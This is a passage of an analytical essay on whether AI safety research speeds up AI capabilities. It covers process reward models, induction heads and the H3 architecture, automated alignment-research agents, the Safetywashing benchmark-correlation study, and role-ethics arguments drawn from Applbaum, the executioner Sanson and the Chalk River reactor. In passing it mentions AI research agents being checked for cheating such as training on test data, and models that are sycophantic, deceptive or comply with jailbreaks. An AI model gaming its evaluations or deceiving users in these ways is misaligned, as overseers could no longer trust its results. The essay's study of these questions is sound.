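It is less clear how much this work contributed to later reasoning models. Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions, but they called that "a natural next step". OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and o1's list of foundational contributors includes Lightman, Kosaraju and Karl Cobbe, who was also a primary author of the 2023 paper. They probably brought skills and data from the safety project. But the recipes that companies have published for such models mostly reward a correct final answer, which is outcome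 supervision, the method that did worse in the 2023 comparison. When the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025 how it trained its R1 model, it listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. OpenAI hasn't published o1's recipe in any detail, so nobody outside the company can show that o1 was trained with process supervision.

Academic researchers openly took up process supervision as a way to make models better at maths. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats it this way, and cites earlier findings that it beats outcome supervision but needs more high-quality data. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), however, cites evidence that existing process reward models typically fail on problems harder than MATH and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step.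 Even so, *LeanPRM* (2026), a paper on checking mathematical proofs, still trains one of its baselines on about 70,000 solutions from OpenAI's PRM800K dataset.

### Induction heads and the H3 architecture

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and other interpretability researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, components of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it. If a novel has already mentioned Mrs Dalloway, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". The researchers argued that these heads account for most of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

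The models they studied were transformers, the standard architecture for language models. Transformers use attention, which compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models are cheaper. They read the text once and carry forward a running summary, x, of fixed size:

x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i,  y_i = C x_i + D u_i,

where u_i is the current input, y_i is the output, and training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. The work grows almost in proportion to the length. In 2022, though, these models were clearly worse than transformers at language.

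To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, turned the induction head into a test. The model reads a string of letters in which a special symbol appears once, followed by some letter. When the symbol appears again at the end, the model has to produce that letter. Attention scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%. Guessing would score 5%. On a related test that required remembering several key-value pairs, the state space models scored 86% and 78%, and attention again scored 100%. Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models lacked two abilities: remembering what had followed a particular event, and comparing tokens across the sequence.

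They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both. It makes three copies of the input, Q, K and V, each multiplied by its own learned weights, and computes

Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V),

where ⊙ multiplies two sequences entry by entry. The inner state space model, SSM_shift, moves each recent token down one place in its memory, so the layer knows what came just before. Multiplying by V then lets a value through only if the right key preceded it. The outer model, SSM_diag, holds that value for the rest of the sequence, and multiplying by Q releases it when the key returns. H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tests.

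H3 also did better than the two older state space models on ordinary web text. Perplexity, the usual measure, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The older models had perplexities of 24.9 and 24.0, H3 had 21.0, and a transformer of the same size had 20.6. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers had 19.6.

This is the most clearly documented case, because Fu and colleagues cite the interpretability work as the source of their tests. But interpretability contributed less than the headline result suggests. An older state space model with two attention layers added scored 19.8, almost as good as the H3 hybrid. Most of the advantage over transformers therefore came from mixing in attention, which needed no knowledge of induction heads. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state space architectures up to the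 later and better-known Mamba, credits H3 with closing most of the gap to attention. It also traces later, faster software to the H3 paper's FlashConv algorithm, which was hardware engineering.

People who want interpretability to be useful cite the same case as a success. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a blog post from Stanford, responds to the complaint that the field hasn't led to improvements in AI, and one of its examples is how work on induction heads led to better state space models.

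H3 worried people who follow AI safety, and in the spring of 2023 they argued on forums about whether to publish interpretability research at all. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, a long-standing supporter of the field argued that researchers should keep their work closed once it could significantly advance the frontier, and share it within a network of people from several organisations who had promised not to use it for that purpose. The author granted that secrecy would slow the research.

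Others thought there was no general answer, and that researchers should judge each result by how much it would help alignment and how much it would help capabilities. One objected that the issue isn't specific to interpretability. In this view, anyone who strongly suspects that a result will advance capabilities should withhold it, as some physicists did with work on fission, but most interpretability results give no reason to suspect this. Another expected simpler models with more computing power to beat hand-designed structure like H3's, as they have beaten most such ideas.

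Someone also suggested that a person who isn't trying to advance capabilities needn't worry much about doing so by accident. The reply was that Anthropic publishes more interpretability research than anyone else and has made no promise to stay away from capabilities work. This is awkward for a safety employee because her colleagues are the people best placed to use her findings, and they can do so before the paper is published. H3 came from university researchers who read published work, so it can't be used to estimate how often safety findings advance capabilities inside a company.

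### Agents that do alignment research

Some safety researchers now build agents to do safety research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision. The task is to train a strong model on the judgements of a weaker one and still get good performance out of it. It stands in for people supervising AI systems cleverer than they are. The score is the share of the gap that the method closes:

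(strong model after weak training − weak model) / (best possible strong model − weak model).

Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and about $18,000 of computing. Their best method also scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, neither of which they had worked on.

A method that gets nearly full performance from a strong model despite poor supervision would interest any capabilities team. But when Anthropic tried the agents' most effective method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. This isn't decisive, because the company tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method, but it is the only result at the scale that matters for acceleration.

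Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents more ordinary safety work in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a study done under Anthropic's fellowship programme. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and a shared leaderboard, wrote up a proposed method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score, and tried again. A second model checked the code for cheating, such as training on the test data.

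For comparison, 28 people with AI safety experience each had up to eight hours to propose methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people had worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed about 85% of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic, while the people's methods closed 20% on average. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favors the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, while Anthropic pays its human researchers $150 an hour.

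Nothing in this loop is specific to safety. Replacing the deception benchmarks with maths benchmarks would turn it into an agent for capabilities research, and it might well work better. Anthropic wrote in April that alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems than capabilities research, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Anthropic has released the code for the August system. Zhang, Sleight and Benton had already released code in March for an agent that automates safety training (*A3*, 2026).

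Still, frontier AI companies have strong commercial reasons to build research agents for capabilities, and they have far more staff and chips for it than a fellowship project. A capabilities team would gain little from copying a system that trains models with two to seven billion weights for half an hour. Automation is therefore the route that could speed up capabilities the most, but it has the least evidence of any effect so far.

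A second result from August suggests a more immediate effect. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on their alignment measure to 65%. The released version scored 72% after full production training. Anthropic called the method roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. If that holds up, a company could get a new model ready for release with much less time and human effort. Customers could have the model sooner, though it would be no more capable. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

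### A reputation for safety

Safety work can also help a company whose engineers never use it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety gains. Ren and colleagues think companies do this to look responsible, especially when the public or regulators are watching, and that researchers do it to win grants. They also observe that people tend to accept a paper as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it.

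Their example is Google DeepMind, which reported a model's results on part of a benchmark called BBQ as a safety measure. BBQ asks questions designed to expose social bias. In one part, the text doesn't settle the answer, so a biased model falls back on a stereotype. Google DeepMind reported a part where the text does settle the answer, which the benchmark's creators had included only as an ordinary reading test for comparison. The example shows that a company labelled reading comprehension as safety, but not that any customer or investor cared.

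There is better evidence that safety work helps labs recruit. Schulman gave alignment as his reason for joining Anthropic, so its reputation for alignment research probably helped it hire a leading developer of ChatGPT. Hiring him may not have sped up capabilities overall, because he might have done more capabilities work at OpenAI.

The effect of safety work on fundraising is harder to trace. Anthropic announced a $450 million investment in May 2023 as money to "scale reliable AI products", which at least appealed to its reputation, but investors could also see that it had one of the best models available. Separating the two influences would require comparing companies with equally good models and different safety records, and there are too few companies for that.

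A safety employee's job title can itself help her company advance capabilities, because a company that wants to look careful can point to the size and quality of its safety team. A critic can therefore rely partly on her title, whereas in the other cases the critic needs to show what her research did. The purpose of the role, which she cites in her defence, is also something the company can use to promote itself.

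### Measuring safety and capabilities together

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed in 2022 that safety researchers should measure their effect on capabilities and publish it. Suppose a model scores 70 on a safety test and 60 on a test of general ability. One technique raises the safety score to 80 and leaves ability at 60, while another raises safety to 80 and ability to 70. The ten-point gain in ability is the second technique's capabilities externality. Because a more capable model can avoid accidents but also do more damage, that technique's overall effect on safety is unclear.

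Under one proposal, researchers measure how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it changes general ability, using a proxy such as image-recognition accuracy, and report both. The method counts as a safety contribution only if it improves safety relative to general ability. The proposal also advises more cautious researchers to look for methods that barely affect general ability.

Their example is anomaly detection, or recognizing when an input is unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image models are generally better at it, so someone could improve anomaly detection just by training a more accurate model. But some methods improve detection without improving accuracy.

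Hendrycks and Mazeika also responded to researchers who think they must advance capabilities in order to study later safety problems. They wrote that there are plenty of neglected problems to study now, and that other people will advance capabilities anyway, so safety researchers can study the results then. RLHF's defenders also argued from replaceability, the claim that someone else would have done the work anyway, but they used it to excuse doing the work first, while Hendrycks and Mazeika use it as a reason to wait.

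### How the Safetywashing study worked

Ren and colleagues, who include Hendrycks and Mazeika, applied a version of this test to existing safety benchmarks rather than to a technique. They asked whether the models that do well on a safety benchmark are simply the most capable ones.

They first needed one number for how capable each model is. They took 12 benchmarks of general ability, including MATH, tests of common sense and exams in school and university subjects, and ran 26 chat models on them (and, separately, 27 base models). They rescaled each benchmark so that the average model scored 0 and the spread was 1, which stops a benchmark with a wide range of marks from dominating. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the set of weights w_1, ..., w_12 that spreads the models out as widely as possible on a single scale. A model's capabilities score is the weighted sum

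w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + ... + w_12 z_12,

where z_j is its rescaled result on benchmark j. The sum captured about 71% of the variation among chat models. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the stronger models, scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion weights scored −7.56.

For each safety benchmark they then computed a Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the models:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

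where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. They scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer.

A correlation needs some standard of comparison. Scores on the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. The capabilities benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

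| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | quality of conversation, as judged by a language model | 78.7% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
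| Chatbot Arena | which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | refusing disguised harmful requests | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

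About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capabilities, including those for alignment with human preferences, which is what RLHF trains for. Scores on the preference benchmarks also rose with the computing power used in training (79.8% for MT-Bench and 61.5% for Chatbot Arena). Larger and more capable models were also more sycophantic and had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so scaling up makes those problems worse.

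The choice of metric can matter as much as the property being measured. Of two common scores for calibration, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had only a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score combines calibration with accuracy, so it improves when a model gets more answers right. Ren and colleagues had expected verbal arguments to be a poor guide to which benchmarks would show high correlations, and the calibration result supports them. At least two of the team also had a stake in the results. Pan had led MACHIAVELLI, which did well, and Hendrycks had led ETHICS, which did badly.

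Ren and colleagues also criticise process supervision. They complain that "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't fully judge, increasingly refers to process-based feedback and better maths results. Their evidence for this is weaker than for their other claims because it relies on models' own scores on GPQA, a hard science exam that capable models naturally do well on. Oversight researchers use GPQA to test whether a person who can't answer the questions can still get the truth out of a model that can, and a model's own score doesn't measure that.

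### What correlation cannot show

Ren and colleagues measured whether more capable models score higher on safety tests, which doesn't establish the critic's claim that safety work raises capabilities. Truthfulness and capability rise together across models, but a technique could still make a model more truthful without helping it with anything else. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust a company that cites TruthfulQA as evidence of safety progress, but much weaker reason to accuse someone who worked on truthfulness of speeding up capabilities.

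A low correlation with capabilities also doesn't prove that safety work won't speed them up. Resistance to jailbreaks has little to do with general ability, but a company that has solved jailbreaks can sell its model to banks and schools that would otherwise refuse it, then use the money to build a larger model. The capabilities score doesn't measure this effect. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't mean a benchmark is good. They also left out interpretability because it had no established benchmarks, so their method can't assess the H3 case.

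With 26 models, unrelated measures would show correlations of around 20 points above or below zero by chance alone. The difference between Discrim-Eval at 33% and AdvGLUE++, a test of resistance to altered wording, at 46% is therefore too small to support much, even though they fall on opposite sides of the 40% line. The very high and very low results don't have this problem. A table of correlations couldn't establish the broad conclusion that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm".

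Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to answering the critic's question by comparing the same model before and after safety training. They rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, school maths or following instructions. Of the ten methods they report, eight kept general knowledge scores level or raised them, and seven did so for maths. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five. The safety training did not make these small models noticeably more capable, and may have made them somewhat less useful.

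But the check rejected only methods that made a model less capable. Chen and colleagues had no rule against methods that made it more capable. That is sensible for a company that wants to keep its product useful, but it is the reverse of what Hendrycks and Mazeika asked for. The check was also coarse, because on samples of 200 to 300 questions, a method failed only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues therefore say it can rule out a collapse in capability but can't certify that capability is unchanged.

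### Altman's objection

In his February 2023 OpenAI essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Sam Altman called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, since they are correlated in many ways. He wrote that OpenAI often had to make progress on both together, and that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

The view that safety and capabilities research are hard to separate has considerable support. Human feedback and process supervision each advanced both, and scores on about half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined correlated closely with capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika partly agree, and call "safety vs. capabilities" a counterproductive framing. Some safety research also has to wait for better models, as Christiano found with debate.

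But Altman's claim is false if it means that safety and capabilities can't be separated. In 2024, more capable models were more sycophantic, yet in 2026 Chen and colleagues reduced sycophancy in a small model while its general knowledge and maths held up. Altman also wrote in the same essay that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needed to increase, which requires telling the two apart.

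His view is also a poor defence for someone in a safety role. If safety and capabilities work were the same activity, her job would also be capabilities work, and a critic could not judge her effect on the pace of AI from her job title.

### Questionnaires and withheld results

Hendrycks and Mazeika attached a questionnaire called the X-Risk Sheet to their 2022 paper, for authors to fill in and print with their research. In the part on the safety-capabilities balance, authors explain how their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and describe a way it might speed up capabilities or bring on dangers sooner. They also state whether the work advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually pursue. Lightman and colleagues would have had to answer yes to that question, because they trained models to solve competition maths.

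Some papers by Hendrycks and his collaborators include a completed sheet, but the practice isn't common in the wider field. Researchers fill in the sheet about their own work after finishing it, when they have a strong reason to publish, so it is more useful as a prompt to think than as evidence for a critic. Ren and colleagues instead want anyone who proposes a new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capabilities. They doubt that good habits will last by themselves. Image recognition researchers once proposed safety measures that controlled for general accuracy, but later work gradually stopped using them.

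A company can also withhold results. OpenAI's 2018 charter said the company expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing over time, while making it more important to share safety research. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up progress. Policies like these depend on how the company classifies its research. RLHF, process supervision and induction heads all came out of work that could be classified as safety, so a rule of publishing safety research and withholding capabilities research would have allowed all three to be published.

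AI companies have since become more secretive for other reasons. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and was holding back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months to protect its competitive position. Such a delay may slow rivals, but the company can still use the work itself. Companies still publish most research labelled as safety, with OpenAI's PRM800K and Anthropic's agents as recent examples. Outsiders can't count the safety results that companies have withheld, or tell whether any were withheld because they would have advanced capabilities.

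## Whether the purpose of a role can license its side effects

An employee in a safety role might answer that these measurements are beside the point. Suppose her technique did bring powerful AI a week or two closer. Somebody had to do her job, nobody could do it without touching capabilities at all, and she did it well. With its missing step filled in, the argument runs:

1. AI companies ought to have people devoted to safety.
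2. Nobody can do that job well without sometimes improving capabilities.
3. If an institution ought to have people doing a job, then whoever does the job well acts permissibly, even when she causes harms that the job makes unavoidable.
4. So a safety employee who does her job well acts permissibly even when capabilities advance.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. The argument rests on the role itself rather than on the balance of results in her own case, so a researcher whose technique did slightly more harm than good could still use it.

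### Whether the job is needed and the gains unavoidable

Most critics of AI companies can accept some form of the first premise. Even someone who wants the companies closed may prefer that they look for dangers while they stay open, as a pacifist may prefer that armies have medics. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, a study of adversarial professions, Applbaum (2000) describes a related argument about soldiers and lawyers. It holds that if some people are going to pursue partisan aims, it is best that everyone does, though it might be better still if nobody did.

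Defended this way, the premise gives the companies a reason to hire safety staff, but it doesn't show that the companies are acceptable. The philosopher Michael Hardimon, who wrote the influential article "Role Obligations" (1994), held that unjust institutions create no role obligations. Anyone who bases their moral authority on a job at an AI company therefore has to think the company is acceptable. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban on advanced AI, don't think these companies are acceptable.

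The second premise is probably true of a career as a whole but false of many individual projects. A surgeon has to cut, but that doesn't excuse a cut in the wrong place. If any worthwhile programme of ten alignment projects will produce at least one commercial gain, a team with gains from six of its ten projects can't attribute all six to the nature of the job. Some safety staff, such as threat modellers, hardly touch capabilities, and the small models that Chen and colleagues trained to behave better became no more capable overall. To use the second premise, the researcher has to show that her particular gain was unavoidable, which takes evidence about her technique and the alternatives to it.

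### The executioner of Paris

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Applbaum tests it on Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, whose job almost everybody in his society thought necessary. In December 1789 the French National Assembly debated whether executioners should have full civil rights. The abbé Maury argued that good men naturally shudder at someone who kills his fellow creatures. Sanson wrote to the Assembly that it had to choose between leaving crime unpunished and accepting that somebody must do the punishing.

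Sanson took over his father's duties at fifteen and served Louis XVI as chief executioner. In January 1793 he beheaded the king for the new republic, and he later beheaded many of the republic's own leaders as they fell from power. In one year of the Terror he received orders to execute more than two thousand people. By the time he retired in 1795 he had presided over nearly three thousand deaths, according to The Paris Review's *The Bloody Family History of the Guillotine*.

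Applbaum stages the dispute as a dialogue between Sanson and the writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier, which the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26 Applbaum, "Professional Detachment"* summarize. Mercier first objects that Sanson kills for pay. Sanson replies that soldiers and doctors are paid too, and that his work has high standards which other executioners are best placed to judge. Mercier asks for a reason that would persuade someone who isn't an executioner. Sanson then appeals to a division of labour, in which the tribunal decides who dies and he carries out the sentence. If he acted on his own opinion of each verdict, he says, arbitrary killing would replace law. Mercier answers that even if the law requires executions, it doesn't require anyone to become an executioner.

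That reply counts against the third premise. A company's need for safety staff is a reason for the company to hire and perhaps a reason for a particular person to apply, but it doesn't guarantee anything about what she does in the job.

Sanson's better argument is that he judged his role as a whole and found it worthy, because a state that keeps its monopoly on violence spares people from vigilantes. He would resign if his work no longer kept order. But having accepted the role, he can't choose whom to execute. If he refused the sentences he disagreed with, each one he carried out would be a killing he had personally chosen, and he would be closer to a hired assassin. A safety researcher could similarly say that she asked once whether alignment research was worth doing, decided that it was, and doesn't reopen the question with each new technique.

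The safety researcher's version of this defence is weaker than Sanson's. If she shelves one technique because it would advance capabilities, the rest of her research keeps its meaning. Sanson could also leave the question of guilt to the court, which had already considered it. The researcher's job is to reduce the risks of AI, and if her critics are right that acceleration makes those risks worse, she ignores part of her own subject when she ignores acceleration.

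Applbaum concludes that the rules of a role are what they are, which may not be what they morally ought to be, a view he calls practice positivism. On this view, there can be jobs that a person can do well only by being bad, and he gives Sanson's as the example. The standards of a job may be poor ones, so "does the job well" in the third premise can't by itself establish that an act is permissible. Applbaum holds that institutions and their roles ordinarily "cannot mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong. A safety role has a far better purpose than an executioner's, and "ordinarily" leaves room for exceptions, but someone still has to show that a safety role is one.

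### "I do alignment, not capabilities"

A researcher accused of accelerating AI may reply that she does alignment, not capabilities. This accurately describes her role in the company, but as a defence it resembles an answer that lawyers gave to Applbaum, which he discusses in *Are Lawyers Liars?* (1998). When he suggested that lawyers are serial liars because they repeatedly try to make people believe things they themselves think false, some replied indignantly that he had misdescribed zealous advocacy.

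Their reply has a respectable philosophical basis. Some acts exist only because a practice does. Without the rules of baseball, a person can run ninety feet but can't steal second base. Perhaps, then, we can describe what a lawyer did in court only by the rules of legal practice, and there is no "otherwise wrong" act for the role to permit. Applbaum calls this the argument of redescription. He agrees that practices create new descriptions of acts but denies that they remove the old ones. A business that goes back on its word may call this non-performance of a contract, but it has also broken a promise.

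His best evidence comes from the American Bar Association's model rules, which forbid lawyers to engage in dishonesty. Suppose a lawyer tells the other side that her client won't settle for less than $100,000, knowing that the client would take $60,000. According to a comment on the rules, people in a negotiation by convention ordinarily don't take statements about an acceptable settlement as statements of material fact. The lawyer has therefore not made a forbidden false statement, even though the other side may believe something false because she wanted them to.

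A company might narrow the word "capabilities" in the same way, using it only for training larger models or raising scores in mathematics and coding. By that definition, nobody on the alignment team does capabilities work. The training run that made the model "more aligned with user intent" still made it better at doing what customers ask. The customers who switched to it and the competitor who copied it did so because of how the model performed, regardless of which team trained it.

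Surgery differs from stabbing because the patient agreed and stands to benefit, and the word "surgery" is shorthand for those facts. A surgeon who operated on an unwilling stranger couldn't use the word as a defence. "Alignment" is also shorthand, for the claim that the model is now less likely to do things nobody wants, and the researcher deserves credit for that if it is true. Similarly, if her critic only calls the project "capabilities work", he leaves out that the model now invents fewer facts.

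### When somebody else answers for speed

A more careful researcher admits that the work speeds up AI development but holds other people responsible for that. On this view, safety staff look after safety, executives and product teams answer for how fast the company moves, and the company weighs the two. Applbaum sets two tests for any defence of this kind. Its supporters must identify the mechanism by which narrow work adds up to a good result and show that it is in place. They must also explain why the whole arrangement being good gives each participant a reason to consider only their own part. He points out that public debate may benefit from containing mistaken opinions, but that this gives nobody a reason to adopt one.

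In *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, Russell (2025) judges that a Canadian safety regulator passed both tests in 2007. Inspectors found that the cooling pumps at the Chalk River nuclear reactor lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators. Linda Keen, who headed the regulator, insisted that the reactor stay shut until its operators installed them. But Chalk River was one of a handful of places in the world that made medical isotopes, and hospitals soon ran short of them for scans and cancer treatment. Keen put the risk of a major failure at one in a thousand, a thousand times what international standards tolerate. Ministers pressed her to reopen the reactor anyway. She answered that her mandate covered nuclear safety and that she had no authority to take isotopes into account. Parliament then passed a law to restart the reactor, and the government dismissed her.

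Russell assumes that Parliament weighed the risks correctly but still thinks Keen was right to refuse. He uses the case to compare three accounts of what a role does. On the balancing account, a role only adds reasons to the ones everybody has, so Keen should have weighed the isotopes and given way. On the shielding account, a legitimate role replaces ordinary morality with its own code. Russell prefers a filtering account, in which a role removes some ordinary reasons from consideration and leaves the rest. He would judge Keen differently if Parliament had been unable to act in time. But it had the information and authority it needed, and it took up the consideration she had set aside.

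For the researcher to rely on the same defence, somebody at her company has to treat acceleration as a downside. A head of product who is in charge of speed but only wants more of it doesn't meet this condition. Whoever weighs the downside needs the power to delay or restrict a release. They also need to know how the technique advances capabilities, and they usually have to learn this from the person who developed it. So if the researcher leaves the question to others, she has to give them the facts they need to answer it.

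Even a well-run company may handle her case badly. Keen and the ministers wanted opposite things, so each had a reason to raise what the other neglected. Dividing the labour in a company likewise works best when safety staff want to wait and product staff want to launch. But when a safety technique also improves a product, the alignment team and the product team both want to ship it, and neither has much reason to object.

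The Chalk River case therefore supports the view that the researcher's role can reasonably let her disregard some of the losses from slowing AI down. If she finds a dangerous flaw in a model, she can recommend a delay without first calculating the lost revenue, or even the good that users would have got from the model, because other people will press those points. The case doesn't support the permission she wants, which is to disregard the harms of speeding AI up.

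Defence lawyers come closer to having permission to let outsiders suffer. In 1973 Robert Garrow, charged with murdering a camper in upstate New York, admitted to his lawyers, Frank Armani and Francis Belge, that he had also killed two missing teenagers, and told them where he had hidden the bodies. The lawyers found the bodies and kept the secret for months, while the police searched and the victims' parents appealed to Armani for information. Russell is inclined to think the lawyers were obliged to keep it, though he finds it a hard case. Their silence is defensible because an accused person plausibly has a right to an advocate who takes his side. A safety researcher has no such client. Her job exists for the sake of the people whom dangerous AI would harm, and acceleration puts those same people at risk, so she can't cite loyalty to them as a reason for exposing them to it.

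A junior employee often can't tell how well her company weighs these things. Collins, in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, argues that members of a large organisation can reasonably do their own part and trust the system, as long as they have independent reason to think it behaves well overall. The trust becomes unreasonable once they learn that colleagues are failing in their part, or that the whole culture is rotten. Collins's example is Australia's biggest banks, where staff forged customers' signatures and charged fees to the dead. A new researcher who has heard that a review committee considers acceleration may rely on the committee until she has sat through several reviews in which nobody mentions it. If her trust was reasonable but mistaken, it excuses her but doesn't justify the decision.

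### What a purpose covers

Hardimon defined a role obligation as a moral requirement attached to an institutional role. The role's function fixes the content of the requirement, and the role supplies its force (quoted in Simmons 2000, *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*). If the function determines what the role requires, it also determines the role's limits. A fire engine may go through a red light on its way to a fire, but not on its way home. Even on the way to a fire, the driver shouldn't take a crowded street when an empty one is just as quick.

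By the same reasoning, the purpose of a safety role covers a method only if the method reduces risk and no available alternative would reduce it as much with less acceleration. Suppose two methods each halve the rate of dangerous errors, but the first brings the next generation of models a week closer and the second brings it a day closer. If the researcher picks the first because the sales team likes it, the extra six days serve no safety purpose. The choice is harder if the second method takes a year longer to develop, because users would go without the protection for that year. Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to measure safety relative to general ability is useful here, since a researcher who never measures capabilities can't know whether she could have achieved the same protection with less acceleration.

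One project also contains several acts, and a safety purpose may justify some of them and not others. Developing a technique that stops a model inventing facts serves safety, and so does using it in a model that the company would release anyway. Publishing the full method serves safety if other companies' models are dangerous without it, but much less if those companies already have something as good. Helping the marketing department present the result as a reason to buy doesn't serve safety at all. The safety purpose of the first step therefore doesn't justify the whole sequence.

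An act can pass both tests and still do more harm than good. If the only way to halve a small risk is to bring a much larger one forward by a year, the job's purpose doesn't justify the trade. Someone has to weigh the harm against the benefit, and the doctrine of double effect adds a condition about what the person intends.

### The same improvement under two job titles

Two hypothetical companies differ in only one respect. At the first, an alignment team trains the model to follow instructions more closely, because people can't control a system that ignores them. At the second, a product team does so because customers have complained. The teams use the same data and method and end up with identical weights. On each company's tests, the share of instructions the model follows correctly rises from 70% to 85%.

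The same customers now buy the same model, and the same rivals copy it. If acceleration harms anyone, the two teams have harmed them equally. Any safety benefit is also the same, so the alignment team's case for the work would be just as true if the product team made it. Yet the third premise of the role argument implies that the alignment team acted permissibly because of its job, while the product team still has to justify itself. It is hard to believe that a person living with the consequences should accept this distinction.

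A team's title does change what an outsider should predict. An alignment team is more likely to check whether a model that follows instructions better also follows harmful instructions better, and more likely to ask for a delay if it does. But the team earns credit for these actions only by taking them, and a product team that ran the same checks would deserve the same credit.

The team's safety role can also make its choice worse. Suppose ten alignment researchers spent six months on the improvement, and the company's product team would have reached it two months later. The alignment team used five person-years of safety research to bring the improvement forward by two months. It could have left the work to the product team and spent that time on a problem that no customer will pay to solve. Using the alignment team was better only if the product team would have done the job carelessly,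 or so late that users would have suffered in the meantime. Safety researchers are scarce, which is a reason not to use them for work that has a commercial sponsor.

### Duties, expectations and the standard of care

Someone who takes roles seriously may feel that all this overlooks their purpose. Hardimon thought that role obligations are central to morality, according to his abstract on PhilPeople, but denied that they are a comprehensive guide. Moreau, in *Morality and Role Obligations*, observes that many of the obligations people feel most strongly come with being a parent, a teacher or a host. Simmons disputes Hardimon's account of the source of such obligations and defends a version of the more usual view. The dispute makes little difference to a safety researcher, because she chose her job and signed a contract.

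Other people plan around the duties she took on. Executives expect an evaluator to report a dangerous result even if it will delay a launch, and users depend on the safeguards she maintains. If she secretly weakened her techniques whenever they looked commercially valuable, colleagues could no longer tell whether a method had failed on its own or because she sabotaged it. So her role gives her a strong reason to act openly. She can decline a project, argue against a release or resign, and others can still rely on the work she delivers.

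These are duties to act, but the role argument requires a permission to impose burdens on outsiders. Applbaum illustrates the gap with two imaginary countries. In Badland, everyone cheats and poisons the neighbours for personal advantage. In Roland, people inflict the same harms, but each does so as the faithful trustee of somebody else, and they pride themselves on their virtue. The person living next to the toxic waste is no better off. Applbaum argues that a promise to wrong a third party has no moral force, and an employment contract is a promise. Sciaraffa, another philosopher of roles, thinks that a person who identifies with her role has an additional reason to fulfil its duties, because doing so gives her life meaning. Many safety researchers do identify with their work. But that reason concerns the researcher's own life, and it is an odd justification to offer someone her work has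 put at risk.

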